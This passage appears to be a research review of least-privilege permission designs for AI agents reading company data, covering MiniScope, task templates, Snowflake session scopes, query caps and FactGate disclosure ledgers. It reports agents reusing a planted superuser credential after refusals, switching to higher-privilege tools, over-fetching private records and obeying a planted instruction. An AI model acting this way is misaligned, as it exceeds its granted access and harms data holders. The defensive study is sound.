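In tests by Zhu and colleagues on synthetic requests to ten real applications, MiniScope added 1% to 7% to the running time. For tasks that spanned several applications, the time rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. When GPT-5 chose the scopes instead, the same tasks took 20.5 seconds and cost an extra $0.063 per request. Commercial models from 2025 found the least permissive set of scopes for 70% to 83% of requests, and open models for 20% to 34%.

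The larger drawback is the demand on the user's attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the simulated user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested scopes that allowed 50 methods when it needed only 32. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting emails, although the interface described the connector as read-only.

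MiniScope can't divide a scope. Gmail's read-only scope opens the entire mailbox, so an agent that needs one email can read all of them without prompting the user again. MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. If the plan is to read every claim along with its note, MiniScope finds the least permissive scopes that allow it. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest that an agent should first compare several adequate plans and look for one that needs only the permissions it already has.

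### When there is no smallest scope

MiniScope's calculation always returns an answer, but the answer can depend on how one measures a scope's size. Suppose the company offers no scope for reading claims alone, but two scopes that include it. One also lets the agent read salaries, and the other also lets it delete claims. Neither is smaller than the other, since each allows something the other doesn't.

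*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measures how often a task has no single smallest set of scopes that covers it. It uses Google's published permission tables for 517 APIs with 23,852 methods, and a similar table for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. Xu calls a set of scopes sufficient if it allows every operation in the task, and calls a sufficient set minimal if no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. About 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones had at least two minimal sets, neither of which contained the other. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so these figures describe the tables and not how often working agents run into the problem.

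One of the tasks is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two scopes are minimal:

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Remaining methods | 142 | 504 |

For a data holder who mainly fears deletion or tampering, cloud-platform.read-only is the better choice. For one who mainly fears disclosure, bigquery is probably better, even though it permits writes, because it allows fewer than a third as many of the methods that leave data unchanged. The number of methods is only a rough guide to exposure, since one method may return a whole table and another only a status code. An administrator who goes by the scopes' names could easily pick the one that exposes more data. MiniScope's cost rule counts all methods alike, so it would favour bigquery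 even for a data holder who mainly fears deletion.

Alternative minimal permissions for the same task can differ widely in scope. For one Microsoft task, listing and creating permission grants, one gives access to 11 endpoints and another to 355. Microsoft rates both at the highest level on its four-level scale.

Xu also asked six frontier models to choose the permission that granted the least extra authority from lists that mixed minimal and larger options. They chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. This suggests that newer models are better at this than those Zhu and colleagues tested, although picking from a list is easier than composing a request. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four measures of risk and better on at least one. Xu recommends that systems show the alternatives to whoever approves the permission, which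 seems right because only the data holder can decide whether disclosure or tampering is the greater danger.

### Predicting the scope from the wording of the task

MiniScope needs a plan, and the agent may have read something malicious before writing it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) sets the permissions earlier, using only the text of the task. A small language model, trained on 500 labelled examples, predicts which of 15 permissions a task requires. The system grants a permission only if the model predicts it, the employee's department is allowed to hold it, and no company policy forbids the combination.

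Noyan tested this on 100 tasks at an invented company and weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by its risk. Compared with granting all 15 permissions, the departmental limits alone removed 27.9% of the total weight, and the limits and the model's predictions together removed 84.4%. These percentages also count permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. In 21% of the tasks, the system withheld at least one permission that the task needed. Before the experiment, Noyan set 10% as the most a company could tolerate.

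Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, did the same job with six examples in its prompt. It withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%, while the trained model did so in 23%.

A single permission called database_read accounted for a quarter of the trained model's unneeded grants. This permission is too broad for the company even when the model predicts it correctly, because answering the train question requires the database but not the salary column. Noyan acknowledges that the model will also grant too much if an attacker poisons the task description.

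### Templates, ceilings and the one-way ratchet

In August 2026 the network company Cloudflare published a design in which people decide the scope once for each kind of task. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, calls the result a task template. A template might let a reconciliation task read three named tables and post to one channel. The number of templates depends on how many kinds of task the organisation has, not on how often agents carry them out.

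At the start of each run, the system limits the template's permissions to those also held by the person or program that ordered the task, then applies any further rules set by the data's owner. If the template for expenses questions covers every office but a trainee may see only their own claims, an agent working for the trainee gets only the trainee's claims, which avoids the confused deputy problem. The resulting permissions are the most the agent can have during the run. The agent receives them as a task grant, and the gateway refuses any request that goes beyond them.

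Silverlock adds a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet, which takes capabilities away from the agent during a run. The policy lists in advance which data is sensitive and which capabilities the agent must give up to read it. When the agent requests sensitive data, the gateway fetches it, then removes the listed capabilities from the whole task, including any work the agent has delegated. The gateway shows the data to the model only after every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the change. Not even a human approver can restore the lost capabilities during that run, so work that needs them has to start as a new task.

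Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. At the start, it can fetch the report, read the ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team. Once it has fetched the report, it loses its connections to the processor, including access to support cases. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the gateway blocks the attempt because the ratchet has already removed access to support cases. The agent can't put the history in the summary either, because the summary accepts only statuses and totals, not free text.

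The ratchet mainly limits where data can go after the agent has read it, so it complements a narrow read scope but can't replace one. If the policy is coarse, the ratchet also blocks harmless work. For example, an agent that reads one sensitive claim might no longer be able to look up a supplier's address online. Holding back each sensitive answer until every component has confirmed must add some delay, but Silverlock reports no measurements of this or anything else. The design is a proposal, and its security depends on the assumption that all of the agent's traffic passes through the gateway and the controlled network.

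Templates suit a nightly reconciliation better than answering questions from 20,000 employees. A template for "questions about expenses" would have to cover nearly every reasonable question, so it would restore much of the broad access it was meant to remove.

Silverlock also expresses doubt that anyone can yet build the model for an agent that serves several people at once. Suppose the finance director and a trainee share a channel with the expenses agent. The agent leaks data if it answers the trainee using something it read for the director, or if it stores the director's answer and reuses it. The company could run a separate agent for each person, or limit the shared agent to data both may see, but either choice makes the agent less useful to the group.

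### What databases allow in practice

Commercial products have begun to include ceilings of this kind. The cloud database company Snowflake offers Restricted Session Scopes, which limit what an agent can do on a user's behalf without changing the user's own permissions. In its published example, an administrator lets agents write only to a sandbox database, which is set aside for experiments, and blocks several powerful roles, including one that reveals masked personal data. Otherwise, the agents "can query any table" that the user may read. If the finance director can read the salary column and nothing masks it, an agent answering the director's train question can read all 20,000 salaries.

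Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes a product that lets an administrator limit reading to approved databases, or to named sections within them, and mask sensitive columns whenever an agent is active. Nobody can loosen the limit from inside a running session. However, several early customers chose to let agents read everywhere and write only to a sandbox. This protects their data from damage but does little to keep it confidential.

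The documentation also describes some gaps. Blocking a role doesn't remove privileges that the agent's main role has inherited from it. A policy for one user replaces the account-wide policy instead of adding to it, so a careless exception can undo the general rule for that user. The policy covers an outside agent only if the agent identifies itself as one or uses an account of the agent type, so an agent that logs in with an employee's ordinary credentials would presumably escape it.

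Many databases lack even this much protection when someone first connects an agent. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, set up nine database systems by following the vendors' quickstart instructions. On most of them, the login in the instructions was a superuser account, which could read and change everything. Some had no authentication.

They then repeated their tests with least-privilege settings, which they took from the vendors' documentation where it existed. These settings mostly block commands that destroy whole tables, and they still let an agent read the application's data. The experimenters had planted a superuser's credential in one table. Agents found and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused them something. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw the credential in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. These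 were small open models, and Kaya and colleagues added this analysis after seeing their first results, so the rates may not carry over to other agents. Still, the trials show that an agent with broad read access can get around strict limits on what it may write. On the systems where the agents were competent enough for a drop in performance to show, the least-privilege settings reduced the share of ordinary tasks they completed by at most 9 percentage points.

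Permissions also tend to widen over time. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job seems harmless. The job then grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team grants even broader access. Microsoft also warns that an agent with separate, reasonable-looking access to email, files and support tickets can combine what it reads in ways nobody approved.

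### When the agent doesn't yet know what it needs

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent often can't tell which data it needs until it has read some of it. The expenses agent may find that many train tickets came from a travel agency that also sells hotel rooms, so only the free-text notes show which purchases were for trains. Without the notes, the agent would get the total wrong, but a scope that included them from the start would also expose the unrelated visit to the oncology clinic.

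Zhou and Zhang suggest a discovery phase, in which the data holder authorizes a small amount of exploration and the agent uses it to form a plan. Any wider access requires a separate approval. Snowflake's object discovery privilege could support the exploration, because it lets an agent list the objects in a database without reading their contents. If the expenses agent could also see the column names, it would learn that the staff table records each person's office, but it would need to read actual claims to learn about the travel agency. The data holder could allow a few sample rows, though this would disclose those rows to the agent.

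An agent that needs more access during a task can ask for it with a step-up request. Microsoft recommends a minimal role as the baseline, with extra permissions that expire when the work is done. Xu's results suggest that asking in stages seldom leads to broader access than asking once. In 23,448 simulated workflows on Google's APIs, an agent that always took the narrowest scope for its next step ended up with the smallest set of scopes for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

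Step-up requests depend on people making good decisions about them. Silverlock compares constant approvals to the confirmation prompts in Windows, which appeared so often that people clicked through them without reading. A planted instruction can also cause an agent to ask for access, and a person who sees "The agent needs to read the notes" can't easily tell whether the request results from the problem with the travel agency or from an attacker's instruction. Under the Agent Access Model, a human can therefore approve a risky action only if the task's ceiling already includes it, and anything beyond the ceiling requires a new task. This is safer, but the expenses agent would have to start again after discovering the problem.

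AC4A lets users choose how the agent responds when it is refused access. The agent can ask for the permission, look for a way around the restricted data, or have a language model draft the missing permission for the user to approve. In a mode called YOLO, the system grants the missing permission automatically, which Sharma and Grossman say isn't secure.

A third approach is to learn from earlier runs. In Silverlock's design, the system compares each template with the logs. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system proposes removing it. If a task fails because the gateway keeps refusing the same request, the system proposes adding the permission. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, and changes affect only future runs. Silverlock warns against relying on repetition alone, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission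 that nobody has used for months may be needed in a rare emergency.

This method works only for tasks that recur, and the logs record what the agent read, which may be more than it needed. If the expenses agent habitually reads the notes, the logs will show that permission in regular use, and the review will have no basis for proposing to remove it.

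## Experiments on how much agents read and how many queries they need

Logs show what an agent read, but to tighten a permission, the data holder also has to know how much of that reading the task required. In experiments, agents fetch private records that nobody asked for even when they can see exactly what each tool returns, which is a reason to tighten access. But agents often need ten or more queries to answer one question from an unfamiliar database, and many fail if a cap stops them early.

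### Fetching more than the request requires

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, gave seven models 720 requests in eight areas that involve private data, including banking, healthcare and smart homes. Each area had six tools, for a total of 48. The banking tools returned the checking balance, the savings balance, recent transactions, account details, cards and the people the customer sends money to. Annotators had identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request.

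All seven models called more tools than that minimum. DeepSeek-v3 called 1.18 times as many and DeepSeek-v4-Pro 2.39 times as many. The average across the models was 1.72 times, or about 0.7 extra calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 also failed to call a fifth of the tools that the requests needed, so its low figure doesn't show that it avoids unnecessary calls. All the models came from Chinese developers, so the figures may not hold for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

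The wording of the request made the biggest difference. Each request had a precise, a moderate and a vague version. The models made almost exactly the minimum number of tool calls when the wording was precise, but 2.7 times as many as necessary when it was vague. For example, the annotators allowed only the checking balance when a user asked for "an update on my finances", but one model also fetched the transactions, savings balance, cards and account details.

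Offering more tools also increased the excess, with the ratio rising as the number of tools grew from 4 to 24, then levelling off at about 2. Most of the added tools came from unrelated areas. A separate test used two models, left out precise requests and offered only tools from the same area. Its ratio was 3.6 with ten tools and about 4.2 with 15 or 20. A company that gives its agent many similar ways to look up employees should therefore expect more unnecessary lookups.

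### When a small chance of being useful is enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the excess as a sensible response to lopsided costs. Let p be the chance that the task needs a certain tool, O the cost of omitting a tool that it needs, and U the cost of calling one that it doesn't. Skipping the tool has an expected cost of p × O, and calling it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × U. Calling is the better choice when

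p × O > (1 − p) × U.

Rearranging gives p > U / (O + U). If r stands for O/U, the cost of an omission relative to an unneeded call, this becomes

p > 1 / (1 + r).

Suppose the expenses agent has to decide whether to read the free-text notes before it answers the question about train fares. If an omission is nine times as bad as an unneeded reading, r is 9 and the threshold is 1/10. If the agent estimates a 20% chance that it needs the notes, skipping them has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and reading them has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so it reads them. If its estimate is accurate, four out of five such readings are unnecessary.

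The company may weigh the harms differently, because the notes mention a visit to an oncology clinic. If it considers an unneeded reading as bad as an omission, r is 1 and the agent should read the notes only when the chance of needing them exceeds 50%. If it considers the reading four times as bad as an omission, the threshold is 80%. Better estimates of p won't resolve this disagreement, because an agent could judge every probability correctly and still read far more than the company wants if it gives too little weight to disclosure.

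Zhang and colleagues present this as an interpretation and did not measure r for any model, but the threshold fits their results. Vague requests make more tools look relevant, and the tools that models called unnecessarily had descriptions closer in meaning to the request than the tools they did not call. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference, so the excess calls are unlikely to be due to chance. But other explanations would predict much of this too, including that models simply answer vague requests more broadly.

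### Permission lists and self-filtering

Zhang and colleagues also tested five instructions that might reduce the excess. These are averages over all seven models:

| Instruction to the model | Tools called, as a multiple of the minimum | Share of the needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 93% |
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly asks | 1.42 | 89% |
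| Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
| First restate what the user is asking for | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

The exact list worked best by a wide margin, but the experimenters could write it only because they already knew which tools the task needed. When they added unneeded tools to the list, the number of unneeded calls grew roughly in proportion. Systems that predict a task's scope or store it in a template usually allow more than the task needs, and the experiment suggests that agents will use the excess.

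The benchmark probably scored clarifying questions too low. Nobody was there to answer them, so it recorded a model that asked one as having made no calls.

Self-filtering needs no list. The model plans its calls, justifies each one by pointing to specific words in the request, and removes any it can't justify before making the rest. Zhang and colleagues measured the result with a privacy-weighted count, which counts an unneeded call once for each category of personal information it exposes. For example, an unneeded call for account details counts four times because it returns a name, part of a social security number, an address and a phone number. On moderate and vague requests to four models, self-filtering cut this count by 43%, but the share of needed tools that the models called also fell, from 94% to 89%.

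Most of the reduction came from the removal step. When models only had to justify their calls, the privacy-weighted excess rose by 9%, apparently because they could find a reason for almost any call. The full procedure was still less effective when requests were vague. When asked for "the latest" on a user's social media, one model kept its calls for posts, messages, followers and account settings, and dropped only the one for analytics.

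Self-filtering may not be much better than asking for restraint. Telling the same four models to access only the minimum data cut the average privacy-weighted excess by about two thirds, though the share of needed tools fell by nine percentage points, compared with five with self-filtering. That test also included precise requests, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The model can fail to follow either method, and neither replaces a gateway that refuses the call.

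An agent that is refused may respond by trying a more powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a test in which eleven models could choose among six tools for each task, three with lower and three with higher privileges, all of them adequate. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models often pick a higher-privilege tool when a lower one would do, and they do so more after a temporary failure. In its example, an error message reports that a personnel system is briefly unavailable, and a second call to the same tool would succeed. A rate-limit message looks much the same, so a data holder who sets a tight rate limit should make sure the agent has no broader tool available.

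### What counts as needed

All the OverAct ratios depend on a strict definition of what a request needs. The annotators accepted only tools that the user's literal words required, and they chose the smaller set when in doubt. If two sets of the same size would do, they chose the one that exposed fewer categories of personal information. This rule always gives a single answer, even though Xu showed that real permission tables often don't give one.

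The definition is hardest to defend for vague requests. The three versions of a request have the same minimal set, so the benchmark scores "an update on my finances" as if the user had asked only for the checking balance. Many people would expect such an update to include their savings.

Human ratings partly support the definition. Zhang and colleagues took 100 cases with at least one unneeded call and asked annotators to imagine being the user and say whether they would have wanted each of the 340 extra calls. They judged 71.2% of the calls unwanted, 17% neutral and 11.8% wanted. For precise requests, 93.3% were unwanted and none were wanted. For vague requests, 63.9% were unwanted, so annotators rated about a third of the calls that the benchmark counts as excess as neutral or wanted.

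These cases averaged 3.4 extra calls, compared with 0.7 across the whole benchmark. So most requests probably caused no extra calls, and a minority caused several.

The ratings also don't account for the data holder. A trainee who asks about train fares might be glad to get colleagues' travel notes too, but that wouldn't entitle the trainee to read them.

### Finding the way around a database

The models in OverAct had little need to explore, because each tool came with a description of what it returned. Databases are seldom labelled so clearly. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how agents query unfamiliar data. They call the resulting mixture of exploration and partial attempts "agentic speculation".

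In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, two small models translated questions into database queries. Either up to 50 copies of a model attempted a question independently and a coordinating agent picked one of the answers, or a single agent kept querying until it judged its answer good enough. More attempts or steps raised success rates by between 14% and 70% in relative terms. The plotted success rates run from roughly 35% to 70%, so the models often failed even with many attempts.

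Much of this work was repeated. The researchers broke the 50 attempts at each question into smaller operations, such as scanning a table or joining two tables, and found that often fewer than 10% to 20% of the operations were distinct. Attempts at the same question are bound to overlap, so avoiding repeated operations would save less work across different questions.

In the second experiment, OpenAI's o3 model attempted 22 tasks twice each, and every task required combining data from two separate databases. It made 12.67 queries per attempt on average. About seven of these explored the tables and columns, four tried out part of the solution, and only 1.26 attempted all of it. When an expert supplied hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38. Only about half of the attempts without hints produced a correct answer, so o3 may have needed more queries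 than it made.

An analyst who has worked with the expenses table for years might answer the train question with one or two queries. A limit of five queries would be generous for that analyst, but an agent like o3 would probably use all five while still examining tables and columns. The experiments measured only agents, so the analyst's number is a guess.

### Counts for newer models

The Berkeley experiments used three old models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 2024 and o3 from April 2025. Some of the same researchers have since tested newer models on a larger set of similar tasks in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 104 questions required at least two databases. Many of the answers had to be extracted from free text or depended on matching identifiers that the databases stored in different formats.

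| Model | Database queries per question | All tool calls per question | Database queries, highest average for one question | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.2 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 24.9 | 33.4 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 48% |

The averages are close to o3's, so newer models still need to explore, although the tasks differ too much to show a trend. Stronger models released since then may need fewer queries or take on harder questions.

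The table also shows that the effect of a limit depends on what the gateway counts. GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the tables, ran several queries and combined the results, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands. A cap on tool calls would favour GPT-5.5 even if both agents read the same data. For one group of questions about software vulnerabilities, agents pulled large amounts of free text from a 95-megabyte collection to clean and match it. A query count barely reflects how much text they read.

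Other kinds of work need more calls. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, includes one worked solution for each of 25 tasks. The median solution takes 33 tool calls and retrieves 15 documents, and the longest takes 67 calls. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), a coding agent at a large technology company made about 3,000 tool calls in 27 sessions, roughly 110 per session. The study covers one agent working with one engineer, and some sessions stayed open for days, but it shows that a single cap for all tasks would be a mistake.

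### What a tight cap costs

The most direct test of a cap on tool calls is in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (Dragic, Rio and Ifrah, 2026). An agent running on DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 258 questions about a synthetic bicycle factory's data under different limits on tool calls. The agent knew its limit from the start and received a warning when it had used about 80% of it.

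With a cap of 10 calls, which cut the agent off on 118 questions, it answered 63.6% of all questions correctly. A cap of 30 cut it off on only 11, and higher caps brought no measurable improvement. The same model scored 87.6% in the main experiment, which allowed 45 turns.

The agent needed only about 13 turns on average when the cap rarely interfered. A data holder who set the limit at that average would stop many legitimate tasks, because the number of turns varies so much between questions. The cap that worked was 30 calls, more than twice the average. The same cap wouldn't suit other work, such as the tasks in *Bank-World*, where the median solution requires more than 30 calls.

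A failed task can also lead to more disclosure. If the agent runs out of queries and the employee asks again, the new task gets a new budget, and the agent may repeat its exploration before getting any further. The company then discloses more data than a higher cap would have allowed in a single run.

A cap of 30 would still allow the 17 yes-or-no answers that reveal Ana's salary. It also wouldn't stop the excess access in OverAct, where a model could open five kinds of financial record in five calls. The company's limit of 200 queries per task is more than enough for honest work, at least on the database questions that Ma and colleagues tested.

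### Reducing the number of queries an agent needs

Telling the agent how much of its budget remains may help. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. With caps of 10 searches and 10 page visits, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3% of the questions right. Raising both caps to 100 increased this to 12.6%. Keeping the caps at 10 but showing the model its remaining budget after every step increased it to 12.8%. Both gains are under three percentage points, and the model is from 2025, but showing the budget requires almost no extra resources. A counter of remaining queries also reveals nothing about the data, unlike a counter of facts disclosed.

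Knowing about a large budget can also encourage an agent to use more of it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents reminded of their budget made more calls when the limit rose from 8 to 16, while agents given a rule for when to stop made hardly any more. Agents rarely stopped on their own, even after judging the evidence they were finding useless, and continuing added about 2.5 calls on average. A high cap therefore works better with a stopping rule.

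Good documentation saves more queries than general advice does. When Ma and colleagues removed the descriptions of the databases and tables along with the hints about errors in the data, agents made between 3 and 9 more tool calls per question. Removing only the hints changed the number by about one. On one dataset, the hints led to more calls because they warned of corrupted identifiers, which agents then examined row by row. A low query count can mean that the agent missed a problem. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 39.4 calls per question instead of 53.5, but it never discovered the corruption and gave wrong answers.

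The company could start by telling its agent that the staff table records each person's office and that some train tickets come from a travel agency. It could also catch mistakes before they reach the database. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second model checks each query for faults, such as a join on the wrong column, and sends faulty ones back for correction without running them.

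Agents can also reuse earlier exploration. In *AgentSM*, Biswal, Lei and colleagues (2026) stored records of how an agent had explored a database and let it consult them when answering new questions. On a small sample, the average number of steps fell from 22.62 to 15.12 and accuracy rose from 25% to 50%. Raw logs made no difference, and the records helped only after the researchers had organised them into labelled sections.

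A cache goes further by storing the answers themselves. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports on an agent in commercial use that searches the web before answering each question. Only 27% of its distinct searches recurred across sessions, but those accounted for 67.3% of all the searches it made. Database queries may repeat less often than web searches, and a cached answer goes out of date when someone updates the table. If the gateway doesn't count answers an agent has already received against its budget, as some disclosure budgets allow, a smaller budget can cover the same work.

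Like a shared agent, both methods can leak data between users, so the gateway has to check the employee's read permission before returning anything stored. Table descriptions are safer to share than answers or sample rows, and they cover much of what an agent has to learn before it can begin.

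## Experiments with budgets that count what has been disclosed

A cap of 30 queries charges the same for the company's total payroll, for the home addresses of the 20 people in the legal department, and for the same addresses a second time. The payroll total is one number that draws on 20,000 salaries. The list contains 20 private facts, and the repeat tells the agent nothing new. Other units price the three requests very differently:

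| Unit of the budget | Total payroll | Legal department's addresses | The same addresses again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rows returned | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Distinct values shown | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Distinct stored facts used | 40,000 | 60 | 0 |

The bottom two rows follow the rules of Wu's FactGate gateway. The payroll total uses 40,000 facts, a record and a salary for each employee. The address list uses a record, a department and an address for each of 20 people.

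If a budget counts rows, the address list uses 20 times as much of it as the payroll total, but if it counts facts used, the total uses several hundred times as much as the list. Neither measure suits every purpose. Disclosing a payroll total probably harms nobody, but a gateway that doesn't count the facts used in a total won't detect an agent that works through the whole table by asking for totals. FactGate therefore keeps separate budgets for what an answer shows and what it draws on.

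### FactGate's three ledgers

For each approved task, FactGate records every distinct fact it has released in one of three ledgers. The result ledger holds the values that appear in answers. The base ledger holds the stored facts behind those answers, including every value that went into a total and every field that a condition tested, but only from rows that met the condition. The outcome ledger holds each condition tested, such as "department is legal", and one entry for each distinct combination of query and result, so even an answer of "none" uses some of the budget.

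Let K be the set of facts already in a ledger, F the set that a new answer would release, and B the budget. FactGate releases the answer only if, in all three ledgers,

|K ∪ F| ≤ B.

The charge is the number of facts in F that are not yet in K. FactGate has to run the query to determine F, so it holds the answer back until it has updated the ledgers. If any of the three ledgers would go over budget, the agent gets nothing and none of them changes.

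Wu illustrates the rules with a table of five rows, which could be five expense claims with a number, a department and an amount. The agent asks for the numbers and amounts of all claims from department S, and three claims match:

| Request | Result values | Base facts | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and amounts for department S | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| The numbers alone, then the amounts alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |
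| A page showing two of the three claims | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first request, limited to amounts above 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| An exact repeat of an earlier request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 7 |

Three claims with two visible values each make six result values. Each claim also adds four base facts: the record, its department, its number and its amount. The two outcomes are the condition on the department and the combination of query and result. Budgets of 6, 12 and 7 would cover every request in the table, but FactGate would then refuse a request for department T because that request needs new facts.

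Helpers share these ledgers with the agent that delegated to them. A helper's budget can be smaller than that agent's but never larger. In the prototype, a person has to approve each helper. The allowance for refused requests isn't shared, however, so ten helpers can get ten times as many refusals as one and learn something from each.

### A sequence of 100 queries

Wu compared these ledgers with simpler limits on a fixed sequence of 100 queries to a ten-row expenses table. The sequence consisted of 6 look-ups of single receipts, 30 pages of listings, 30 rewordings of the same condition, 30 repeated totals and 4 follow-up questions that depended on earlier answers. Only 16 queries needed a fact that earlier ones hadn't used. Together, the 100 answers drew on 18 base facts.

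Each limit was set at 70% of what the whole sequence would use in that limit's own unit:

| Limit | Size of the budget | Queries answered | Base facts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column permissions only | None | 100 | 18 |
| Query count | 70 | 70 | 18 |
| Row count | 175 | 58 | 18 |
| Result ledger only | 7 | 76 | 18 |
| All three ledgers | 7, 12 and 18 | 36 | 12 |

PostgreSQL's row-level security correctly allowed every query, because each was permitted and it keeps no running total of disclosures. With all three ledgers, FactGate refused query 37, the first with a reworded condition, because answering it required base facts beyond the 12 allowed.

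As expected, a ledger with a limit of 12 stopped at 12. The more useful finding is that the limits on query and row counts, set at the same 70%, held back nothing. The sequence exaggerates this weakness because many of its queries repeat earlier ones. A tighter cap of 36 queries would have stopped at the same point as the ledgers, but when Wu recalculated the result with the most revealing queries first, 36 queries released all 18 facts. The ledgers released 12 in each of the three orders tested, and in two of those orders they refused the first query because it exceeded the budget by itself.

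The result ledger alone also let all 18 base facts through, because a total adds only one visible value however many records it covers.

The ledgers also answered only 36 queries, about half as many as the query count allowed. Most of the 64 refusals were for the same few missing facts, which the scripted agent kept requesting in different ways. A real agent might have changed its approach.

### How an agent responded to a refusal

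Wu tested this in 36 runs with an off-the-shelf coding assistant based on Claude models. The assistant had information about which columns existed but not about the budget. In half of the runs, it queried the table through FactGate, with budgets of 10 result values, 18 base facts and 12 outcomes. In the other half, only row-level security applied.

For the legitimate task, the assistant had to list a department's receipts of at least 1,000 and say how many receipts the department had in total. In both settings, it first counted the rows and then requested all the receipts sorted by amount. Row-level security allowed the full listing, but FactGate refused it in all nine runs because it would have shown too many values. The assistant then limited the request to receipts of at least 1,000, and FactGate answered.

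All 18 runs of this task ended with the correct answer, after a median of five steps in both settings. Without the ledgers, the assistant saw a median of 14 distinct values, including receipts it didn't need. With them, it used 6 of its 10 result values. The refusal removed some of the unnecessary reading that Zhang and colleagues measured, without depending on the model to limit its own reading. FactGate reported to the assistant only that the budget was exhausted, not which ledger had run out.

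This evidence is encouraging but slight. The table had ten rows, the task was easy, and the question already contained the correct response to the refusal. An agent that needs the free-text notes to identify train tickets can't solve its problem by adding a condition.

### Probing questions and the size of the budget

In the other 18 runs, the assistant had to find the amount of the department's largest receipt while asking only for counts. When row-level security was the only control, it used binary search, and after 19 or 20 questions it had usually narrowed the amount to a range less than 1 wide.

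Under FactGate, the assistant got six answers in each of the nine runs. Its opening count had no condition and used one of the 12 available outcomes. Each of the five threshold questions used two, one for the new condition and one for the new combination of query and result. That left one outcome, too few for another threshold question. The assistant tried 17 more questions across the nine runs and got no answers. It ended with a range 625 wide in seven runs and a wider range in the other two.

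A requester who knows more at the start gets closer to the answer on the same budget. Wu also ran a scripted search that assumed the amount was below 2,048. It narrowed the amount to between 1,888 and 1,919 with a budget of 12 outcomes, and found the exact figure, 1,910, with a budget of 24.

The 17 questions that reveal Ana's salary would use 34 outcomes, plus a few for the conditions that single her out, which is well within FactGate's default budget of 128. A budget of 12 would stop the search early, but it would also stop legitimate work after about six questions that each use a new condition, which is too few for exploring an unfamiliar database. The base ledger doesn't protect her salary either, because it records the salary as used once a count includes her and adds nothing when later questions narrow down the figure. If her salary must stay secret, the company has to exclude the salary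 column through the read permission.

In another test, Wu set a budget in advance for a series of 28 reporting queries. FactGate rejected five of them for reasons unrelated to the budget. Of the other 23, it refused one, because the series needed 1.8% more base facts than the budget allowed. Doubling the budget let all 23 through. In the scripted search, doubling the budget also exposed the hidden amount. Wu simulated eight budget sizes and found none that allowed all the reporting queries and still protected the amount. The two tests used different data, so they don't rule out such a budget, but they show that the range of workable budgets may be narrow.

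The base budget is also awkward to set because, if a task legitimately needs a total over the whole table, the budget must cover every value in the column being totaled. Once the agent has asked for the company's total payroll, the base ledger lists all 20,000 salaries as used, so only the result and outcome ledgers still limit requests for individual salaries.

### Coverage and cost

FactGate can count the facts behind an answer only if it has a rule for every operation in the query. To find out how often it does, Wu stopped changing the system, wrote 40 new questions and had Claude write a database query for each. FactGate accepted 22 of them, or 55%. It had accepted 70% of an earlier set, but Wu had extended the system after seeing where it failed on that set, so 55% is the better estimate for new questions.

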